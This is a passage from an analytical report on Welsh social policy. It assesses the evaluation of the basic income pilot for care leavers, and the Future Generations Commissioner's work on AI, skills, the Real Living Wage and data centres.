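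Ministers offered the money to everyone who qualified and nearly everyone accepted, so the researchers could not allocate it at random. They will instead compare recipients with a similar group who did not receive it. Coram Voice, a children's rights charity, is surveying both groups. The method is weaker than a randomised trial because the groups may differ in ways the researchers cannot see. For example, young people in the comparison group may have faced different rents, job markets or council services if they live elsewhere or turned 18 in another year.

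The researchers published their statistical analysis plan in 2025, before any impact results, which makes it harder to select favourable outcomes afterwards. But even with 600 people in each group, they could easily miss a difference in the employment rate of less than about eight percentage points if that rate is near 50%.

The economic evaluation will compare the pilot's costs with its benefits to recipients, public services and wider society. This should help to answer the Petitions Committee, which had heard a lot about the cost of a basic income and much less about possible savings.

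### What recipients and professionals reported

So far, the evidence comes from recipients' own accounts. Bezeczky and colleagues report that 72 young people, about one recipient in nine, took part in interviews or focus groups. Researchers heard from 41 early in the scheme, 14 around halfway through and 36 a few months after their last payment, and some took part more than once. The participants were volunteers, and Bezeczky and colleagues warn that people who were struggling badly or were very busy may have stayed away. They also warn that some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

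*Basic Income for Care Leavers in Wales Pilot Evaluation* (Mathur, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) covered the first group, who supported paying care leavers from the age of 18 without conditions, though some feared that two years would be too short. Later interviewees largely agreed, according to the Welsh Government's summary of the 2026 report. One described the payment as a "little safety net" that had let them save enough to live alone without worrying about losing their home. Annalise, a young mother from Caerphilly, told Big Issue that she could buy formula, toys and clothes for her son without worrying.

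Many interviewees said they felt less stressed and more in control of their lives. They could afford hobbies, travel and time with friends. Some moved to better or more secure housing, but a shortage of homes limited their choices. Some fell into arrears or debt soon after the payments stopped.

The accounts of education and work are mixed. Some recipients paid for courses, equipment or transport to college, and some waited for work they wanted instead of taking the first job available. Others felt less urgency about finding a job. Many said that stable work was hard to find anyway. A head of service told the researchers that some young people who had been doing well, and sometimes working, stopped because they no longer needed the wages.

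Professionals who supported the recipients had mixed views. They saw some young people thrive, learn to drive or gain qualifications, and others finish in much the same position as they started. They also reported that a smaller number had bought drugs or become more vulnerable to exploitation. Recipients needed less practical help, so some talked to their advisers about relationships and ambitions, while others "disappeared" from services. Many professionals wanted to attach conditions to the payments, such as attending education or advice sessions. Recipients valued the lack of conditions, partly because other people had made so many decisions for them in care.

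The end of the scheme was difficult for many recipients. Some moved to Universal Credit, where they had a much lower income and new requirements to meet. Savings helped some of them, but others spent theirs quickly, and the most common regret was not having saved more. Few interviewees had used the financial advice on offer. Some said they had not needed to budget carefully while the payment covered their needs.

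The interviews are good evidence of how the money could help or harm particular people. They don't show how often either happened, or how recipients would have fared without it. A young woman may be right that she could not have afforded a course without the money, but she cannot know whether a bursary or a part-time job would have paid for it. According to Hutt (2026), the researchers expect to publish impact results in 2027, with an annual report early in the year and a final report in the summer. Until then, neither supporters nor critics can say whether the pilot raised or lowered employment among care leavers.

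### Criticism and the decision to stop

James called the payment "exactly the same" as existing welfare support, but the rules were different, since Universal Credit falls as earnings rise and usually requires people to look for work. Jane Dodds, the Liberal Democrat leader in Wales, replied that every recipient got a basic income and that, for her, the reported improvements in mental health made the scheme worthwhile.

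The inclusion of asylum seekers drew harsher criticism. Andrew RT Davies (2025), another Conservative member, accused ministers of wanting to pay "illegal immigrants" £1,600 a month. Welsh councils had looked after these 74 young people as children, and they qualified under the same rules as other care leavers.

Davies also demanded the full evaluation before the May 2026 election. He had a fair point about accountability, because voters had to judge a prominent government policy without knowing its effects. But the last few payments continued past June 2025, and many of the most important effects, such as whether recipients kept a job or a home, would only appear later. The report that ministers published in February 2026 contained interviews and focus groups but no measurements of impact.

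In late 2023, with the first recipients still months from their final payment, the government said that the scheme would end in 2025 because of its cost. *Universal basic income* (2023), an article by academics that the University of Salford also published, reported the decision and called it a missed opportunity. Ministers cited real-terms cuts to their budget, which are a reason for not spending the money but not evidence of whether the payment worked. The scheme will have ended before the results come out in 2027.

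They will also go to a different government. Plaid Cymru formed a minority administration after the May 2026 election (Morning Star, *Wales has a new government. Now it must deliver on housing*, 2026). The new First Minister, Rhun ap Iorwerth, made NHS waiting times, the cost of living and better-paid jobs central to his programme (Nation.Cymru, *Welsh Government sets out four-year plan with pledges on NHS, jobs*, 2026).

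His government's main plan for cash support is a £10-a-week child payment. Before the election, Plaid sources told the BBC that a pilot would initially help about 15,000 children in households claiming Universal Credit (*Payments for poor children promised by Plaid Cymru*). This is not a basic income, because families would have to be on a means-tested benefit. But a spokesperson told Nation.Cymru that Plaid intended to use the same legal power as the care leavers pilot, a general power to promote well-being.

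The plan for a Welsh child payment has met the same obstacle. Groves (2026) reported in *Welsh child payment scheme stalled until UK Treasury agrees tax rules* that the Welsh Government cannot start the payments until the UK Treasury agrees to tax and benefit exemptions. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Plaid demands UK Government ‘green light’ for Welsh child payment* that in October 2026 the UK's work and pensions secretary did not confirm that families would keep the money without deductions from their benefits.

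### What the pilot can show about a universal payment and automation

The pilot tested generous, unconditional support for young people leaving care. If the comparison is sound, ministers could learn from the 2027 results whether two years of payments improved recipients' health, housing, education or employment, and whether the benefits justified the cost. The pilot has already shown that a Welsh government can deliver a basic income to a small group under its existing powers.

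A universal payment would reach people in very different circumstances from the pilot's recipients. Most 18-year-olds have no mortgage, established career or elderly parent to look after, and care leavers often can't rely on family for money. Their choices about work are little guide to those of a 45-year-old on the median wage, who might also face higher taxes to fund the scheme. The recipients were spread across 22 council areas, about 29 in each on average, so the pilot could not measure how paying everyone in a place affects rents, wages or local businesses. Howe's preferred trial would have provided some evidence on those effects.

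Recipients knew that the payments would stop, which gave them a reason to save or train that a permanent income would not. The time limit may also have discouraged some from giving up a job. The sudden loss of income they described would not arise in the same way under a permanent UBI.

The pilot offers only indirect evidence about Frayne and colleagues' argument that a basic income would cushion people changing occupation as work is automated. Some care leavers used the money to train or to wait for a better job, while others lost some of their motivation to work, and displaced workers might respond in either way. But ministers did not select recipients for being at risk of losing their jobs to technology, and the outcomes they set for the evaluation do not include the pilot's effects on employment. Unlike a typical care leaver, a shop worker who loses a job after 20 years may have skills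 that employers no longer want and a family to support.

A proposal from Luke Fletcher, a Plaid Cymru member of the Senedd, would have come closer to testing that argument. In the October 2023 debate he called on ministers to consider a basic income pilot for workers moving from high-carbon sectors to greener industries. These workers would lose their jobs because of climate policy, but researchers could still follow experienced workers through a change of occupation and compare them with others who received only the usual benefits.

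## Artificial intelligence, pay and skills under Derek Walker, 2023 to 2026

Derek Walker became commissioner in March 2023, while young people were still joining the care leavers pilot. Like Howe, he has warned that Wales is not ready for new technology and that too many of its workers earn too little. But his main proposal on pay is the Real Living Wage, the voluntary hourly rate that the pilot's payments roughly matched. It raises the income of people who have jobs, whereas a basic income also goes to people without them.

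### AI in Walker's strategy

Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030, Cymru Can ("Wales can"), has five missions: putting the Act into practice, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and a "well-being economy", which puts social and environmental results ahead of growth for its own sake. *Cymru Can* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026), a briefing for the government elected that May, places AI under the economy mission.

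Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), an online summary of the strategy, lists health care, transport and education as areas that AI and digital technology could improve. Walker wanted organisations to adopt AI in ways that support human rights, well-being and fairness. He also thought Wales had a skills gap and lacked infrastructure and, in some areas, data. Almost one in five people in Wales lacked basic digital skills, the highest proportion in the UK.

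The strategy identifies people aged 75 and over as the most digitally excluded, but younger people and women as more at risk from automation. A retired person who can't book a doctor's appointment online needs help, but not because automation threatens their job. A 25-year-old call-centre worker may use computers all day and still lose work to automation, and basic digital training would do little for them. The one-in-five figure is therefore a better guide to who will struggle to use online services than to who will struggle at work.

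### AI and skills in the 2025 report

In the *Future Generations Report 2025*, Walker found that the Welsh public sector was "not adequately prepared" for either the benefits or the risks of AI. His main evidence was that public bodies and Public Services Boards had left AI out of their well-being objectives. Subjects missing from these objectives can easily escape the commissioner's scrutiny.

Most of the risks he described were to privacy, the climate and people who already face discrimination. On employment, he noted that the Wales TUC was examining what AI could mean for job security and fair treatment at work, but reported no results. He asked public bodies to consider AI in their long-term workforce planning, and recommended that the Welsh Government set up a commission to examine AI's impact on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and to give the country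 a clear direction. A commission with that remit might help a council decide how to redeploy its payroll staff, but it is less clear that it would look at a private call centre.

Howe's 2020 chapter relied on estimates of how many jobs machines could change, and she misread some of them. Walker gives no estimate in his chapter on the economy, so he avoids her errors, but readers can't tell which workers or areas he thinks are most exposed. That makes it hard to judge how urgent the problem is compared with the many others in the report.

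Walker is much more specific about green jobs. He cites research showing that the shift to a zero-carbon economy will directly affect about 20 per cent of jobs in Wales. About 150,000 jobs already fit that economy, while people in another 140,000 will need to retrain. He found that too few people were in apprenticeships and training in the sectors that should grow, and the next generation of workers there may be even less balanced between men and women than the present one. Women make up 27 per cent of the workforce in construction, social housing and retrofitting, but only 3 per cent of those starting apprenticeships.

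Walker also drew attention to class. In Wales, 71 per cent of young people from working-class backgrounds have jobs, against 74 to 78 per cent in the other UK nations, and only 56 per cent reach A-level standard or its equivalent. He asked for an action plan by 2027 to provide the skills for a low-carbon economy, improve education after 16 and reduce these inequalities. Better qualifications could help people change occupation for any reason, including AI. But training electricians and retrofitters for climate policy may not suit office workers whose tasks are now done by software.

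By July 2026 AI was more prominent in the office's reporting. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has a three-page chapter called "AI & the Future", and AI is one of its two areas of "critical focus", alongside food. But Walker's online summary of the year lists results on wages, food, climate, health and culture, and does not mention AI.

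### The Real Living Wage

No known statement by Walker supports or opposes a basic income. He has campaigned for the Real Living Wage since at least November 2024, when he called for Wales to become a "Real Living Wage nation" in *Wales can be a Real Living Wage nation*.

The campaign suits his office's limited powers, because a Welsh council or health board can choose to pay more than the legal minimum. To become accredited, an employer must pay all its own staff at least the Real Living Wage and have a plan for contracted staff, such as cleaners employed by an outside company. *Increases to Real Living Wage hourly rates* (Jones, 2026) reported that the rate outside London would rise by 65p to £14.10 an hour.

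Walker's 2025 report recommends that every public sector organisation commit by 2027 to a plan for accreditation. When he published it, only 13 of the 56 bodies under the Act were accredited, including three of the 22 councils. He offered Rhondda Cynon Taf council, which had phased the change in over six years, as an example to others.

He also reported that the share of workers in Wales earning the Real Living Wage fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023, while Scotland's share was 91 per cent. The share can fall without employers cutting pay, because the rate goes up and some wages don't keep pace. The 27-point gap with Scotland is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

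In 2026 his office announced that the number of accredited public bodies had risen by 38 per cent since the report. It gave no totals, but a 38 per cent rise from 13 would make 18. The office's briefing for the new government applies the same percentage to a different group, the 27 bodies that "supported" the recommendation. A rise from 13 to 27 would be 108 per cent, so most likely 27 bodies support the recommendation and about 18 are accredited.

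Five more accredited bodies in little over a year is real progress, though it would still leave about two-thirds of public bodies unaccredited. It is unclear how much of the increase is due to Walker, because accreditation can take years, as in Rhondda Cynon Taf, and some of the five may have started work before he made his recommendation.

Most low-paid work is outside these bodies. Walker therefore asked the Welsh Government to identify the sectors where private firms fall short and to make plans with them. He also wanted accreditation to be a basic condition for any business that receives government support. Public purchasing could also help raise pay, since Welsh public bodies spend over £10 billion a year on goods and services, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Well-being Economy*.

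Walker cites favourable views from employers. In the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can Newsletter* (2025), he wrote that three newly accredited firms, Coaltown Coffee, Fabulous Welshcakes and Ogi, had seen better morale and job satisfaction. These firms volunteered, presumably because they expected to afford the rate. Their experience is weak evidence of how it would affect a care home or a café on a thin margin that has to pay it to qualify for a grant.

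### How far a wage floor protects workers

A wage floor can help when technology makes a job easier to fill. If software takes over the skilled part of a clerk's £18-an-hour job, more people can do the work, so the employer may advertise the next vacancy at a lower rate. An accredited employer can't pay less than £14.10 an hour, so the pay for that job can fall by no more than £3.90.

The wage floor does not protect workers from losing hours. If someone on £14.10 an hour goes from 35 hours a week to 20 because a machine does the rest, their weekly pay falls from £493.50 to £282. In the 2025 report, Walker wrote that a satisfactory hourly rate is not enough if hours are low or erratic, and he urged public bodies to seek a further accreditation called Living Hours.

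A better-paid worker who loses their job may have more savings, but after that they depend on redundancy pay, benefits or another job. A basic income would continue, though it might replace only a small part of the lost wage. A full-time job of 37.5 hours a week at £14.10 an hour pays about £529 a week, compared with £60 a week in Autonomy's cheaper model.

A wage floor also does not help people who do unpaid work. Walker cites an Oxfam Cymru estimate that up to 96 per cent of care work in Wales is unpaid, and says women do most of it. He called for Wales to consider care in its economic plans but did not discuss it in detail. Howe saw recognising this work as one of the main reasons for a basic income.

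Brown thought low wages held back automation, so higher pay could also speed it up. A machine that costs a shop £13.80 for every hour of work it replaces would cost more than staff on the previous Real Living Wage of £13.45, but less than staff on £14.10. The shop's remaining jobs might be better and more productive, but there would be fewer of them.

Economists have a similar worry about the legal minimum wage. Lancaster University's *Is the era of rapid increases in the minimum wage over?* describes growing concern that further large rises could make firms less willing to recruit. It cites the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, on the lack of evidence about minimum wages as high as the UK's. The risk from a voluntary rate is smaller, because firms that can't afford it need not sign up. That risk would increase if ministers made accreditation a condition of business support, as Walker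 wants.

### The Welsh Government's reply

The Labour government replied to Walker's recommendations in March 2026, two months before it lost power. It supported the call for every public body to plan for accreditation (Welsh Government, 2026). Its replies to the other proposals on AI, skills and pay were more guarded than some of their labels suggest.

| Walker's recommendation | Reply | Explanation |
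|---|---|---|
| A commission on AI | Not applicable | Ministers already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and ethical guidelines for public bodies |
| A skills action plan by 2027 | Adopted | A Net Zero Skills Action Plan dated from 2023 |
| Real Living Wage plans for low-paying sectors | Accepted in principle | Ministers already worked with Cynnal Cymru, which runs accreditation in Wales |
| Accreditation as a condition of business support | "Considering positively for the future" | A sub-group was considering fair work measures for supported firms |

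Ministers could also point to the Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, which promises economic growth, better public services and skills for "an AI-shaped future". They had launched it the previous November, as reported in Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government sets out long-term plan to harness AI for public services* (2025). The plan and the advisory group cover much of what Walker meant by a national direction, but the reply did not address his request to examine AI's effect on workforce planning.

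The reply on skills is harder to accept. Walker asked for a new plan, and ministers classed the request as adopted by citing a plan that was already two years old when he asked. He had found in 2025, with that plan in place, that Wales was "not yet prepared" to meet the demand for green jobs. His office's claim that public bodies have adopted 22 per cent of his recommendations needs similar caution, because some bodies may have been describing work they were already doing.

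After the May 2026 election, Walker had to make his case to a new government. That month, in the newspaper article *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026), he urged ministers to choose long-term action over short-term fixes. According to his office's briefing, he planned to request an updated response to his recommendations by 1 November. No such response had come to light by early December. Plaid Cymru has promised to review the Act and to work with him on making its results measurable, which could give him another chance to raise AI and work. His next statutory report is not due until 2029.

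### The statements of November 2026

That month Walker's office published a statement headlined *Workers need Real Living Wage to prepare for a changing world* (2026). The headline does not mention AI or automation, and climate policy and an ageing population are also changing work. Higher pay could plausibly help people prepare for any of these changes, because they could give up a second job to make time for a course, or save enough to afford one. Howe and Autonomy made much the same argument for a basic income.

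Later in November Walker called for a pause in approvals of new AI data centres. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) reported that he wanted national guidance and safeguards in place first, and decisions made in line with the Act. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) reported that CPRW, a countryside charity, backed him on environmental grounds.

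The previous Welsh Government had welcomed these investments. Its economy secretary, Rebecca Evans, called AI infrastructure a "necessary precondition for our future economy", the Caerphilly Observer reported. However, the number of long-term jobs is likely to be modest. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* describes the centres as highly automated, with few permanent staff for the land and resources they use. The UK Government has said its two AI growth zones in Wales, areas it has chosen for this kind of development, could support around 3,400 jobs in the north and at least 5,000 in the south. These figures include temporary jobs and together equal about 0.6 per cent of the Welsh workforce.

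The UK Government expects £10 billion of investment in the southern zone, or up to £2 million for each job. It has set aside £5 million per zone to help local businesses adopt AI and local people learn new skills.
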